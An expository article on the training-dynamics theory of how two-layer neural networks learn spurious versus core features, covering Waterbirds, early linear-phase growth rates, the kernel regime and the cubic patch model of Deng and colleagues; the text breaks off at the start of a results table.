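# How two-layer neural networks learn spurious and core features: theory of the training dynamics

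## Core features, spurious features and the two-layer network

A neural network classifier learns by adjusting numerical weights until its outputs fit the labels of its training examples. Often more than one property of the input fits those labels. A spurious correlation is a link between the label and a property with no real bearing on it, which holds for most of the training data but may fail elsewhere. The standard example is the background of a photograph, and *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* starts from the observation that deep classifiers are known to rely on backgrounds. Theorists study which property gradient training learns first, how fast, and whether learning of the property that really determines the label can catch up later. Most of the proofs concern networks with a single hidden layer, called two-layer networks because they have two sets of weights.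 These are about the simplest models in which the question is still interesting.

The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, mallards and puffins, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against forest. The bird is the core feature because it always determines the label, in training and at test time. The background is the spurious feature because it agrees with the label on most training images but does not determine it.

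### Groups and accuracy

The label y is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background b is +1 for water and −1 for land. Examples with b = y form the majority group, and those with b = −y form the minority group. The majority fraction q is the share of training examples in the majority group, and the minority fraction is ε = 1 − q. Waterbirds has q = 0.95 and ε = 0.05. At q = 0.5 the background carries no information about the label, and at q = 1 it predicts the label perfectly.

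A classifier that outputs b and ignores the bird is right on every majority example and wrong on every minority example, so its average accuracy is q × 1 + ε × 0 = q and its minority-group accuracy is 0. On Waterbirds, it would score 95% on average without having learned anything about birds. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Experimental papers usually count four groups, one for each combination of y and b. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang et al., 2023) derives the same average and minority-group accuracies, q and 0, for a two-layer network after an initial stretch of training.

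Real networks fall between the two extremes. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a 50-layer image network with pre-trained weights, on the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, of which only 56 belong to the smallest group, waterbirds on land. After 300 passes through the data, the network classified every training image correctly. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average, with the groups weighted as in the training set, but only 60.0% on the worst group. After a single pass, the same kind of network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, close to the background-only classifier's 95% and 0%.

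The theoretical papers use conflicting notation for the strength of the correlation. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, and LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, both use inputs made of ±1 coordinates. Both write λ, but with opposite meanings. Deng and colleagues build their inputs from image-like patches, as do Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Both papers use α, but for different quantities.

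| Work | Symbol | What it measures | In terms of q | Value when q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | λ | share of examples where the two features agree | λ = q | 0.9 |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar | λ | share of minority examples | λ = ε = 1 − q | 0.1 |
| Deng and colleagues | α | chance that the spurious feature matches the label | α = q | 0.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | β | chance that the spurious feature is flipped against the label | β = 1 − q | 0.1 |

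In the last row, Chen and colleagues also flip the core feature, with probability α, so it too is imperfect. In one of their experiments, α is 0.25, and β is 0.1 in one half of the training data and 0.2 in the other. A classifier using only the core feature would then be right 75% of the time, and one using only the spurious feature 85% of the time, so the spurious feature is the better predictor on that training data. In the other three papers, the core feature is never wrong, so something else must explain why a network relies more on the spurious feature.

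### The network, the loss and one training step

A two-layer network with p hidden units, or neurons, computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + a_pσ(w_p·x) = Σ_j a_j·σ(w_j·x).

Here x is the input, a list of d numbers. Each neuron j takes the dot product of x with its input weight vector w_j, also of length d, and applies the activation function σ to the result. The most common choice is the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The output weight a_j determines how much the neuron affects f(x) and in which direction. The predicted label is the sign of f(x). The details vary between papers. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide the sum by p, while Deng and colleagues use the cube z³ instead of the ReLU and fix the output weights.

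The margin of an example is m = y·f(x). It is positive when the prediction is right, and larger when the network is more confident. Training lowers the average of the logistic loss,

ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)),

over the training examples. What matters for the dynamics is the slope of this curve. Differentiating gives ℓ′(m) = −1/(1 + e^m), and the size of that slope,

g(m) = 1/(1 + e^m),

is the loss weight: the factor by which the loss scales an example's contribution to the gradient.

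| Margin m | Loss ℓ(m) | Loss weight g(m) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.02 | 0.982 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

An example that the network already gets right with margin 4 has about 28 times less loss weight than it had at margin 0. An example that the network gets badly wrong has nearly the maximum loss weight. With 100 training examples and q = 0.95, every margin is near 0 at the start, and the 95 majority examples have a total loss weight of 47.5, against 2.5 for the five minority examples. If the network then learns only the spurious feature, with margin 4 on the majority and −4 on the minority, the totals become about 1.7 and 4.9 (own calculation), so the minority examples now have the larger total.

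Qiu et al. and LaBonte and Muthukumar both multiply the loss by 2, so their loss weight at margin 0 is 1 instead of 0.5. This has the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

Gradient descent repeatedly moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. For N training examples and a learning rate η, one step is

w_j ← w_j + η · (1/N) Σ_i g(m_i) · y_i · a_j · σ′(w_j·x_i) · x_i

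a_j ← a_j + η · (1/N) Σ_i g(m_i) · y_i · σ(w_j·x_i).

In the first line, each example adds a multiple of its input x_i to the neuron's weight vector. The multiple is large when the example has a low margin, and its sign depends on the label and the sign of the neuron's output weight. With a ReLU, σ′ is 1 if the neuron is active on the example and 0 otherwise, so an example does not update neurons that are inactive on it. The second line changes the neuron's output weight according to how strongly the neuron responds to examples of each label. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the same updates using a small random batch of examples at each step.

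When the core feature is perfect and q is below 1, the loss itself does not favour the spurious feature. At q = 0.95, a classifier that uses only the background cannot bring the average loss below about 0.20 (own calculation), because raising its confidence on the majority also raises its loss on the minority. A classifier that uses the bird can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by growing its margins. If training still produces a network that relies on the background, the cause must be the path that gradient descent takes and how long it runs.

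Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that a network with enough weights can also reach zero training loss by using the spurious feature for the majority and memorising the few minority examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar rule this out by drawing fresh examples at every step, so the network never sees an example twice and memorising doesn't help. Qiu and colleagues do the same in their main experiments.

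### Splitting a neuron's weights

A network may have thousands of weights, and no one can follow them all by hand. The theory gets around this by splitting each weight vector into parts that point in different directions:

w_j = (core part) + (spurious part) + (remaining part).

Suppose the first coordinate of the input carries the core feature and the second carries the spurious feature. A neuron with input weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.03, −0.05) then has a core part of size 0.1, a spurious part of size 0.8 and a remaining part of size about 0.06. It is a spurious neuron because its weights concentrate on the spurious feature. A core neuron's weights concentrate on the core feature.

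Because the core and spurious directions are perpendicular, the gradient step splits into a part along each, and each part has its own update rule. Suppose, as in the patch models, that an input contains the core feature as y times a fixed direction and the spurious feature as b times another. The update along the core direction contains y·y = 1 for every example, so all examples push the same way. The update along the spurious direction contains y·b, which is +1 on the majority and −1 on the minority, so the two groups push in opposite directions. At the start, with every loss weight at 0.5 and q = 0.95, the net push is 0.5 for the core part and 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45 for the spurious part (own calculation, for two features of equal strength and a neuron that is active on the same mix of both groups). The core feature is therefore slightly ahead. At least in this simple case, correlation alone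 does not put the spurious feature ahead, and it must also appear more strongly in the input or be easier to compute.

Theorems in this field typically bound these sizes after a given number of training steps, with a lower bound on the spurious part of some neuron and an upper bound on the core part of every neuron. Deng and colleagues track the dot products of each neuron's w_j with the core and spurious directions. Chen and colleagues add a coefficient for the noise in each training example, which measures how much the neuron has memorised that example. LaBonte and Muthukumar track four parts because their core feature is XOR, which is +1 when two ±1 coordinates differ and −1 when they match, and so involves a plane rather than a single direction. For a neuron with a positive output weight, the component along (1, −1) in that plane helps and the component along (1, 1) hurts. They call these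 the signal and opposing parts. The other two are the spurious part and an orthogonal remainder.

The core and spurious parts of a neuron's weights affect each other's growth because they share the output weight a_j, the on-off state of the ReLU and, most importantly, the loss weights. If growth in the spurious part raises the margins on majority examples, the loss weights of most examples shrink, which also shrinks the gradient on the core part. This coupling causes much of the difficulty in the proofs.

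Tracking the weights as well as accuracy is also useful in practice, because a network can hold a usable core feature in its hidden layer while its predictions still rely on the spurious one, and accuracy alone would not reveal this. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* retrained only the last layer of networks that had gone through ordinary training, using held-out data where the spurious correlation was broken. The features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from methods designed to resist spurious correlations.

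### Feature learning and the linearised regime

All of this assumes that the hidden weights move a meaningful distance. They need not. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, studied a situation they call lazy training, in which the network fits its data while its weights hardly change. The mechanism is a matter of scale. Multiply the network's output by a large number α. To change the output by 1, the weights now have to produce a change of only 1/α in the unscaled network, and so they move only about 1/α. Over such a short distance the network is almost exactly equal to its linearisation, the straight-line approximation

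f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where θ stands for all the weights and θ₀ for their starting values. This is still a curved function of the input x, but it is linear in the weights, and training it amounts to a classical technique, kernel regression. Hence the other names, the kernel regime and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime.

The opposite case is feature learning, or the rich regime, in which the hidden weights turn towards the relevant input directions. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a popular view in which the network first identifies a low-dimensional representation of the input and then fits the best model within it. Here, that representation would consist of the core and spurious directions. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) explains that the regime of a very wide network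 depends on its initial scale, learning rate and width, and adds that networks in practice often operate far from the lazy limit. For a two-layer network, Chizat and colleagues show that dividing the sum over neurons by p, as LaBonte and Muthukumar do, is the critical scaling at which the hidden weights can keep moving however wide the network is.

The difference matters for spurious features because growth compounds when w_j and a_j can both change. The gradient update to w_j is proportional to a_j, and the update to a_j grows with w_j, so each speeds up the other. For example, if two features start at size 1 with growth rates of 1 and 0.5, compound growth brings them to about 55 and 7 after 4 units of time. With the rates frozen at their starting values, as in the linearised network, they reach 5 and 3 (own calculation, with the loss weights held constant). The faster feature is therefore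 more than seven times as large as the slower one with compounding, but less than twice as large without it.

Experiments on deeper networks support this. George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, trained copies of the same network from the same starting weights, one normally and one in a nearly linear regime, and compared them at equal average training loss. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, both copies learned the easy examples first, but the gap between easy and hard was wider under normal training. With random labels on 15% of the images, the normally trained copy spent a larger part of its training on the correctly labelled ones before memorising the rest. They report the same effect when the easy examples are those that a spurious feature predicts. An analysis of only the linearised regime would therefore probably understate how much earlier networks learn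 spurious features than core ones.

Researchers have still learned a good deal from linear models. Sagawa and colleagues' 2020 paper used a two-layer ReLU network with a frozen random hidden layer, training only the output weights and reweighting the loss to give each group equal influence. On synthetic data with q = 0.9 and a much noisier core feature, a small network had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while very large networks levelled off at around 55%. Increasing network size did not raise this error when q was 0.5 or when the spurious feature was not informative enough relative to the core feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression (2025)* proves a trade-off in a linear model between reliance on the spurious feature and test loss, which implies that using the spurious feature can improve performance on data that resembles the training set.

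Such models cannot represent well a difference in complexity between the two features. In the synthetic data above, noise levels alone determine which feature is harder to estimate, but Sagawa and colleagues note that in real data the label may be a more complex function of the input than the spurious attribute is. For example, no linear score can compute XOR. The scores at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same sum as those at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but XOR requires the first sum to be negative and the second to be positive. A linear model given an XOR core feature and a one-coordinate spurious feature will therefore use the spurious one, so it can't be used to study whether the core feature could overtake the spurious one.

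A linearised network can represent XOR, but it needs many more examples to learn it than a network that learns features. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) proves that, when there is no spurious feature, ordinary SGD on a two-layer ReLU network learns XOR from a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs d, up to logarithmic factors. The kernel regime needs on the order of d² examples. For d = 1,000, that is about a million examples, compared with a thousand times some power of a logarithm. A kernel analysis would therefore rule out learning XOR at the sample sizes where a feature-learning network first becomes able to learn it, with or without a spurious feature.

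*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel (2025)* disputes so sharp a contrast. It argues that meaningful features can be defined in the lazy regime too, and that they change during training. That may well be right, but it does not change the sample counts for XOR. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks (2023)*, a set of notes largely about the linear regime and its uses, concludes that linearised networks are significantly less powerful than fully trained ones.

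Chizat and colleagues note that any network stays close to its linearisation at the beginning of training. Lazy training is the less expected case in which the two are still close when training stops.

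## The first training steps, when the network is still nearly linear

Early in training, a network behaves like a model that is linear in its weights, but that model can still be a nonlinear function of the input. In *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved that for two-layer networks on high-dimensional data, the early output is also very nearly linear in the input. This makes early training simple enough to solve and gives a first answer to which feature grows faster.

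### Why the network starts out linear

Hu and colleagues train with the squared loss, ½(f(x) − y)², instead of the logistic loss. Their neurons start in matched pairs whose output weights cancel, so the network initially outputs zero everywhere. The inputs have mean zero and squared length close to d, and any two are nearly perpendicular, as Gaussian inputs are in high dimensions. The theorem requires somewhat more than d training examples and, when both layers train, somewhat more than d² hidden units. It covers the ReLU and other common activations with bounded slope, but not the cube z³ that Deng and colleagues use, which leads to a different threshold.

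Under these conditions, the network and a linear model trained on the same data with the same learning rate η give nearly the same outputs for about d·log(d)/η steps. This holds for any bounded labels. If the inputs vary by a comparable amount in every direction, the linear model comes close to its best fit in that time. Afterwards, unlike in lazy training, the network can leave the linearised regime.

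Training the first layer of a ReLU network on one example changes the output on another in proportion to the dot product of the two inputs, times the share of neurons active on both. For perpendicular inputs and random weights, that share is a quarter. In 1,000 dimensions, typical pairs are so close to perpendicular that the share stays between about 0.245 and 0.255 (own calculation). Because the share is almost constant, examples influence each other almost entirely through their dot products, as in a linear model.

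The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. The proof shows that the non-linear part of this effect is smaller than the linear part by a factor of d^α, with α below 1/4, so for d = 1,000 the factor is less than about 5.6. In experiments, the network and the linear model agreed much more closely than this guarantee implies. With d = 50, 256 hidden units and 20,000 training examples, their losses were indistinguishable for 1,000 steps, after which the linear model stopped improving and the network continued to improve. Hu and colleagues saw similar agreement in networks with four hidden layers that told cats from horses in photographs shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. On full-size photographs, a convolutional network departed from the linear model sooner.

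### How fast each feature grows

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, apply this result to spurious features. They write each input as

x = v_c + v_s + ξ,

where v_c is the core vector of the example's class, v_s is a spurious vector that can occur in either class, and ξ is Gaussian noise. For Waterbirds, there would be one core vector for each kind of bird and one spurious vector for each background. All these vectors are perpendicular to each other, and the strength of a feature is its length, ‖v‖. The network and the loss are those of Hu and colleagues.

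A linear model that starts from zero makes predictions near zero for a while, so its error on each example is close to the label itself. Every step therefore adds almost the same vector to the weights, a multiple of the average of y·x over the training set, and the outputs grow in proportion to the number of steps t. Theorem 4.1 gives the network's output when the input is a single feature vector. For a class with label y, and up to small errors,

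f(v_c) ≈ y · (2ηζ²t/d) · ‖v_c‖² · n_c/N

f(v_s) ≈ y · (2ηζ²t/d) · ‖v_s‖² · (n_same − n_other)/N.

Here ζ is the average slope of the activation at the start, which is ½ for the ReLU. N is the number of training examples and n_c is the number in the class. The last two counts are the numbers of examples containing v_s in the same class and in the other class. Strength is squared because it enters once when the examples move the weights along v_s and again when those weights multiply an input that contains v_s.

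Take 1,000 training examples, half of them waterbirds, with q = 0.95. There are 475 waterbirds on water and 25 landbirds on water, so the last factor is 0.45 for the water background and 0.5 for the waterbird. For any two balanced classes, the factors are (2q − 1)/2 and 1/2. The spurious feature therefore grows faster when

(2q − 1) · ‖v_s‖² > ‖v_c‖².

At q = 0.95, this requires a spurious vector only about 5% longer than the core vector. At q = 0.6, where 2q − 1 is 0.2, the spurious vector must be more than √5 ≈ 2.24 times as long (own calculations). When the two features are equally strong, the core feature is always ahead, which agrees with the single gradient step worked out earlier.

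In a minority example, such as a waterbird on land, the bird raises the output and the background lowers it. If the same inequality holds, the output starts moving towards the wrong label, ignoring the effect of noise.

Corollary 4.2 compares the groups within a class. All waterbirds share the same core contribution, so the difference between those on water and those on land comes from the background. For balanced classes, the gap between their outputs is (2ηζ²t/d) · (2q − 1) · ‖v_s‖², plus noise. This expression does not include the strength of the core feature, so the two groups can become separable even when the core feature is growing faster, provided that the gap exceeds the noise. Yang and colleagues build on this result in their method, SPARE, which finds minority examples by clustering the network's outputs after the first epoch or two.

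These formulas hold for only about √(d^(1−α)/η) steps. With d = 1,000, η = 0.1, α = 0.1 and the unspecified constants set to 1, that is about 70 of the roughly 69,000 steps in the linear phase. By then, the network's output on a feature of length 1 would be about 0.002, compared with a target of 1 (own calculation).

Theorem 4.1 also assumes, without proof, that the network and the linear model agree on bare feature vectors with no noise. Hu and colleagues' result does not cover these vectors because it applies to inputs that resemble the training data. Yang and colleagues support the assumption with an experiment on coloured digits. Corollary 4.2 does not need the assumption because it is about whole examples.

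The conditions on the inputs also bound the data's variation in every direction. A vector that appears in half the examples must therefore have bounded length, while the whole input has length about √d (own deduction), so almost all of each input is noise. This is a poor description of a photograph whose background fills most of the frame.

### Where the linear phase ends

Strength and correlation set the initial growth rates, but noise matters more by the time the linear model has converged. Yang and colleagues define a feature's noise-to-signal ratio R as the standard deviation of the noise along its direction divided by its length. They treat a feature with a smaller ratio as simpler. Theorem 4.3 concerns balanced classes after about d·log(d)/η steps. On a majority example, it bounds the core contribution by

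|f(v_c)| ≤ √2 · R_s/R_c + small terms,

where R_s and R_c are the ratios of the spurious and core features. With R_s = 0.1 and R_c = 1, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14 to an output whose target is 1. With equal ratios the bound is 1.41, which rules out nothing of interest.

The proof compares two linear models on the majority examples. The first uses only the spurious feature, fits every label apart from the noise, and has an expected loss of R_s². The second is the best linear model. If the core feature contributes an amount F to it, the noise in that feature alone makes its loss at least ½F²R_c². The best model's loss cannot exceed the first model's, so ½F²R_c² ≤ R_s², which is the bound.

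This argument leaves out the minority, so the theorem requires the minority fraction to shrink towards zero as the training set grows. With q = 0.95, R_c = 0.1 and R_s = 0.01, the main term of the bound is again 0.14, but the best-fitting linear model has a core contribution of 0.90 and a spurious one of 0.09 (own calculation, with unlimited data). When the core feature is nearly clean, even a 5% share of counterexamples is enough to make the linear model use it. With R_c = 1 and R_s = 0.1, the core contribution is 0.09 and the spurious one is 0.80, so the spurious feature dominates, consistent with the theorem.

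More generally, if the spurious feature has no noise, the best linear model relies on it more than on the core feature when R_c² > 2q(1 − q)/(2q − 1). The table compares this condition with the one for the first steps (own calculations).

| | q = 0.95 | q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Net correlation, 2q − 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Spurious feature grows faster at first if ‖v_s‖/‖v_c‖ exceeds | 1.05 | 2.24 |
| Noise-free spurious feature dominates the best linear fit if R_c exceeds | 0.32 | 1.55 |

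The two conditions depend on different properties of the features. If the core feature has little noise, a strong spurious feature can lead early in training and still have a smaller role than the core feature in the best linear fit.

Yang and colleagues illustrate their theorems by training LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits. Each of the five classes consists of two digits, and 99.5% of the training images in a class share one colour, leaving about 250 minority images out of 50,000. Up to the second epoch, colour almost entirely determined the network's output on the majority group they plot. The outputs also separated the majority from the minority groups, and the differently coloured minority groups from each other. After full training, accuracy was 0.0% on the worst group and 20.1% on average, about chance for five classes.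 The experiment supports the general picture but provides little evidence about the thresholds, because most theories would predict that the network learns colour first when the correlation is this strong.

### Growth rates in the kernel regime

The condition for the first steps does not depend on using the squared loss. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition of the same form for the logistic loss, in the kernel regime of an infinitely wide network. This is expected because, when the network's output is zero, the slope of each loss is a fixed multiple of the label.

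They assume that the core and spurious features pass through two subnetworks with no weights in common, and that the output is the sum of the two. The kernel, which measures how much training on example i changes the output on example j, then has two parts:

K(x_i, x_j) = β_c · y_i · y_j + β_s · b_i · b_j.

The numbers β_c and β_s are their feature strengths. Averaged over random starting weights, the core subnetwork's output initially grows towards the label at rate β_c/2. The spurious subnetwork's output grows towards the spurious attribute b at rate (2q − 1)β_s/2, so the spurious feature is faster when

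(2q − 1) · β_s > β_c.

If this holds, the majority's loss, evaluated at the average margin, falls below its starting value of log 2 ≈ 0.69 for some time, and the minority's rises above it. The theorem does not specify how long this lasts.

Strength here means the size of a kernel component. In a linear model, that size is the square of the vector's length, so the condition agrees with the one from Yang and colleagues' theorem. Fazla and Hashemi instead use length as the strength when they test synthetic inputs of the form (β_c·y, β_s·b), where β is a length. They report that the behaviour changes where (2q − 1)β_s = β_c, but for these inputs their theorem implies (2q − 1)β_s² = β_c². At q = 0.6, the spurious feature would have to be 5 times as long as the core feature under the reported condition and 2.24 times as long under the squared one (own calculation).

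When feature strengths vary between examples, a minority example with a clear core feature and a faint spurious one can improve from the start, even while the rest of its group gets worse. An approximate calculation of how the rates change suggests that the minority's decline can begin to slow immediately. With β_c = 1, β_s = 2 and q = 0.95, the average minority margin starts falling at a rate of 0.4, and that rate initially shrinks by about 0.35 per unit of time (own calculation from the paper's formula).

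Separate subnetworks are a strong assumption, since the two features share neurons in an ordinary two-layer network.

### What a linear analysis leaves out

In all three analyses, a linear function can detect the core feature, but it cannot detect XOR. The XOR label agrees with each coordinate exactly half the time, so the average of y·x, which drives the linear model's first steps, has no core part. The average's spurious part is 2q − 1, which is positive for every q above 0.5. The best linear fit is (2q − 1)·b, or ±0.9 at q = 0.95, and it misclassifies every minority example (own calculation). During the linear phase, the network therefore learns the spurious feature rather than the core one, however weak the spurious feature is, so the strength threshold no longer applies.

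A linear model also cannot rank difficult features against each other. The XOR of two coordinates and the product of ten both get a push of exactly zero, although a network could take far longer to learn one than the other. The noise-to-signal ratio can't rank them either, because it measures noise against a single feature vector, which these features don't have.

In the first steps, the two layers also do not compound each other's growth. The spurious and core contributions both grow, but the ratio of spurious to core stays at (2q − 1)‖v_s‖²/‖v_c‖².

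The theorems cover only the linear phase. Yang and colleagues argue informally that the spurious feature's contribution persists after this phase, because it already fits the majority, and that the network then overfits the minority. Hu and colleagues leave the later dynamics to future work.

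## Feature strength and group imbalance in two-layer convolutional networks

In the first steps of the linear phase, the ratio of the spurious contribution to the core contribution stays fixed, so a feature that grows twice as fast stays twice as large. The ratio changes if a neuron's growth along a feature depends on how strongly the neuron already responds to it, because a small lead then widens. Deng and colleagues study a network whose neurons grow this way from the first step, and derive conditions on feature strength and group imbalance under which each feature is learned first.

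### The patch model

Each input is a set of patches in random order, and each patch is a d-dimensional vector. One patch is β_c·y·v_c, where v_c is the core direction, and another is β_s·b·v_s, where v_s is the spurious direction. Since v_c and v_s are perpendicular unit vectors, β_c and β_s are the feature strengths. The remaining patches are Gaussian noise. The proofs use three patches, which for Waterbirds would represent the bird, the background and irrelevant detail.

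The network applies every neuron, here also called a filter, to every patch and adds up the cubes:

f(x) = Σ_j Σ_p (w_j·x^(p))³.

The network needs no output weights because cubing a number preserves its sign. A filter that points along v_c therefore gives a positive output for waterbirds and a negative one for landbirds. The initial weights are random, with a small standard deviation σ₀.

Write c_j = w_j·v_c and s_j = w_j·v_s for the two projections of a filter. The core patch then contributes y·β_c³·c_j³ to the output, and the spurious patch contributes b·β_s³·s_j³. Leaving out a small overlap with the noise, one step of gradient descent is

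c_j ← c_j + 3ηβ_c³ · (G_maj + G_min) · c_j²

s_j ← s_j + 3ηβ_s³ · (G_maj − G_min) · s_j².

G_maj is the sum of the loss weights over the majority group, divided by the number of training examples, and G_min is the same for the minority group. The strength is cubed because the slope of the activation contains the squared response to the patch, which gives two factors of the strength, and the step then adds a multiple of the patch itself to the weights, which gives the third.

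At the start, every loss weight is about 0.5, so G_maj + G_min is 0.5 and G_maj − G_min is (2q − 1)/2. Both updates then have the form

x(t+1) = x(t) + ηA·x(t)²,

with A = 1.5·β_c³ for the core feature and A = 1.5·(2q − 1)·β_s³ for the spurious one.

The square also makes a projection that starts below zero slow down as it rises towards zero. Only projections that start positive grow rapidly, which is the case for about half of the filters for each feature (own deduction).

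### How a small difference in A becomes a large gap

For small steps, the solution of the growth rule is very close to

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − ηA·x₀·t),

which becomes infinite after 1/(ηA·x₀) steps. In the network, the loss weights shrink before that happens, but the formula describes the approach well. With x₀ = 0.01 and ηA = 0.01, the projection takes 5,000 steps to double to 0.02, 2,500 more to reach 0.04 and 1,250 more to reach 0.08. It reaches 1 after 9,900 steps, having spent half of that time getting from 0.01 to 0.02.

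A second feature that also starts at 0.01 but has a 10% smaller coefficient reaches only 0.092 by the time the first reaches 1, so it is about 11 times smaller. If both start at 0.001 instead, it is about 100 times smaller. If both grew exponentially from 0.01 at the same two rates, the second would reach 0.63 by the time the first reached 1 (own calculations).

The formula also limits how far the slower feature can get. If both start at the same size, then by the time the faster one blows up, the slower one has grown by a factor of

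1 / (1 − A_slow/A_fast).

The slower feature grows by this factor regardless of the starting size. With a smaller start, the faster feature has to grow more, so the gap between them widens.

Theorists call this argument the tensor power method, after an algorithm for decomposing tensors (arrays with three or more indices). Each step of the algorithm squares the components of a vector, so the largest soon dominates. Deng and colleagues take the lemma they need from Allen-Zhu and Li's 2020 paper on ensembles and distillation.

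When β_s = 2β_c and q = 0.95, the ratio of the core coefficient to the spurious one is 1/(8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14. If both projections start at the same value, the core projection has grown by only about 16% when the spurious one blows up (own calculation).

### The theorem and its two conditions

Theorem 2.2 covers the first T₀ steps, where T₀ is of order 1/(ηβ_s³σ₀). This is the blow-up time from the formula, up to logarithmic factors. During these steps, and up to constants and logarithmic factors,

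- the spurious projection grows by between (2q − 1)·ηβ_s³·s_j² and q·ηβ_s³·s_j² per step
- the core projection grows by between q·ηβ_c³·c_j² and ηβ_c³·c_j² per step.

After T₀ steps, with high probability, the largest spurious projection is at least of order 1/β_s, while the largest core projection is still at its initial order, σ₀. A spurious projection of 1/β_s contributes β_s³ × (1/β_s)³ = 1 to the output, while a core projection of 0.01 with β_c = 0.5 contributes about 0.0000001. The sign of the output is therefore b, so the average accuracy is q and the minority accuracy is 0, as the opening section described.

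Deng and colleagues then read two conditions off these bounds. If even the slowest spurious growth is faster than the fastest core growth, the network learns the spurious feature first. This happens when

β_c³ < (2q − 1)·β_s³.

If the slowest core growth is faster than the fastest spurious growth, the network learns the core feature first. The factor q cancels, leaving

β_c > β_s.

Under the first condition, the cut-off for β_c/β_s is the cube root of 2q − 1, which is about 0.97 at q = 0.95 and 0.58 at q = 0.6. Neither condition applies to ratios between the cut-off and 1. This range is narrow when the correlation is strong, but at q = 0.6 it includes all core features with 58% to 100% of the spurious feature's strength.

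The band probably results more from the bounds than from how the network learns. The second condition uses bounds that leave out the minority examples, even though these examples weaken the spurious feature and strengthen the core one. No bounds are needed at the start, when all the loss weights are equal and the two values of A are known. Both the weights and these values then stay nearly constant for most of the time. In the example with x₀ = 0.01, the projection is below 0.5 for 9,800 of the 9,900 steps. With β_s = 1, one such filter contributes less than 0.125 to the output, which keeps the majority's loss weight above 0.468. If the projections start out equal and small enough, the network should therefore learn the core feature first throughout the band (own calculation).

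The formal proof covers the first condition only when the core feature is much weaker than the spurious one, because it assumes that β_c³ shrinks towards zero as the dimension d grows, while (2q − 1)·β_s³ does not. The cut-offs of 0.97 and 0.58 are an informal extension. Following earlier work on momentum, the proof also assumes that the filters' responses to the noise patches stay small throughout, so it does not rule out that a network would start memorising individual examples.

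### The effect of the starting weights

So far both features have started with equal projections. In general, the blow-up time is 1/(ηA·x₀), so the network first learns the feature with the larger product of coefficient and starting projection. A feature with a 10% smaller coefficient can still be learned first if its best filter's starting projection is more than about 11% larger.

*The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2022) restates Allen-Zhu and Li's result for two sequences that each grow by a coefficient times the r-th power of their current size, with r at least 3. Let S be the largest ratio of the second sequence's coefficient to the first's. If the first sequence starts more than S^(1/(r−1)) times as large as the second, by a small margin, the second stays near its starting size until the first has become large. At r = 3, a feature that starts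 just over 1.41 times as large as another becomes large first, even if the other has twice the coefficient. Under the squared rule, it would need to start just over twice as large. Higher powers therefore give the random starting sizes more influence relative to the coefficients.

With several filters, the largest starting projection among them is the one that matters for each feature. For 40 filters, the number Deng and colleagues use in their synthetic test, this maximum is usually between 1.7 and 2.6 times σ₀, and it varies independently for the two features. Near the threshold, the outcome therefore depends largely on chance. The core feature would still be learned first in nearly 40% of random starts if the spurious coefficient is 10% larger, but in only about 1% if it is twice as large (own calculations).

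### The synthetic test and the benchmarks

Deng and colleagues tested the theory on data generated from their own model, with 10,000 training examples, d = 50, 40 filters and q = 0.98. With β_c = 0.2 and β_s = 1, ordinary training to convergence gave a worst-group accuracy of 0.00% and an overall accuracy of 97.71%, almost exactly the 0% and 98% the theory predicts. The spurious projection rose quickly as the training loss fell, while the core projection barely changed. Adding momentum to gradient descent sped up learning but did not change the accuracies.

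They then swapped the strengths, with β_c = 1 and β_s = 0.2, and kept q at 0.98. The network now learned the core feature, even though the spurious one still agreed with 98% of the labels.

At q = 0.98 the cut-off for β_c/β_s is about 0.99, and the two experiments use ratios of 0.2 and 5, both far from it. Because strength is cubed, the spurious coefficient in the first experiment is 120 times the core one (own calculation). The results support the predicted direction, but they don't show whether strength is cubed or squared, and neither experiment falls in the undecided band.

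On real data, ordinary training ended with a worst-group accuracy above zero. Deng and colleagues report the following results for two image datasets and one dataset of online comments.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
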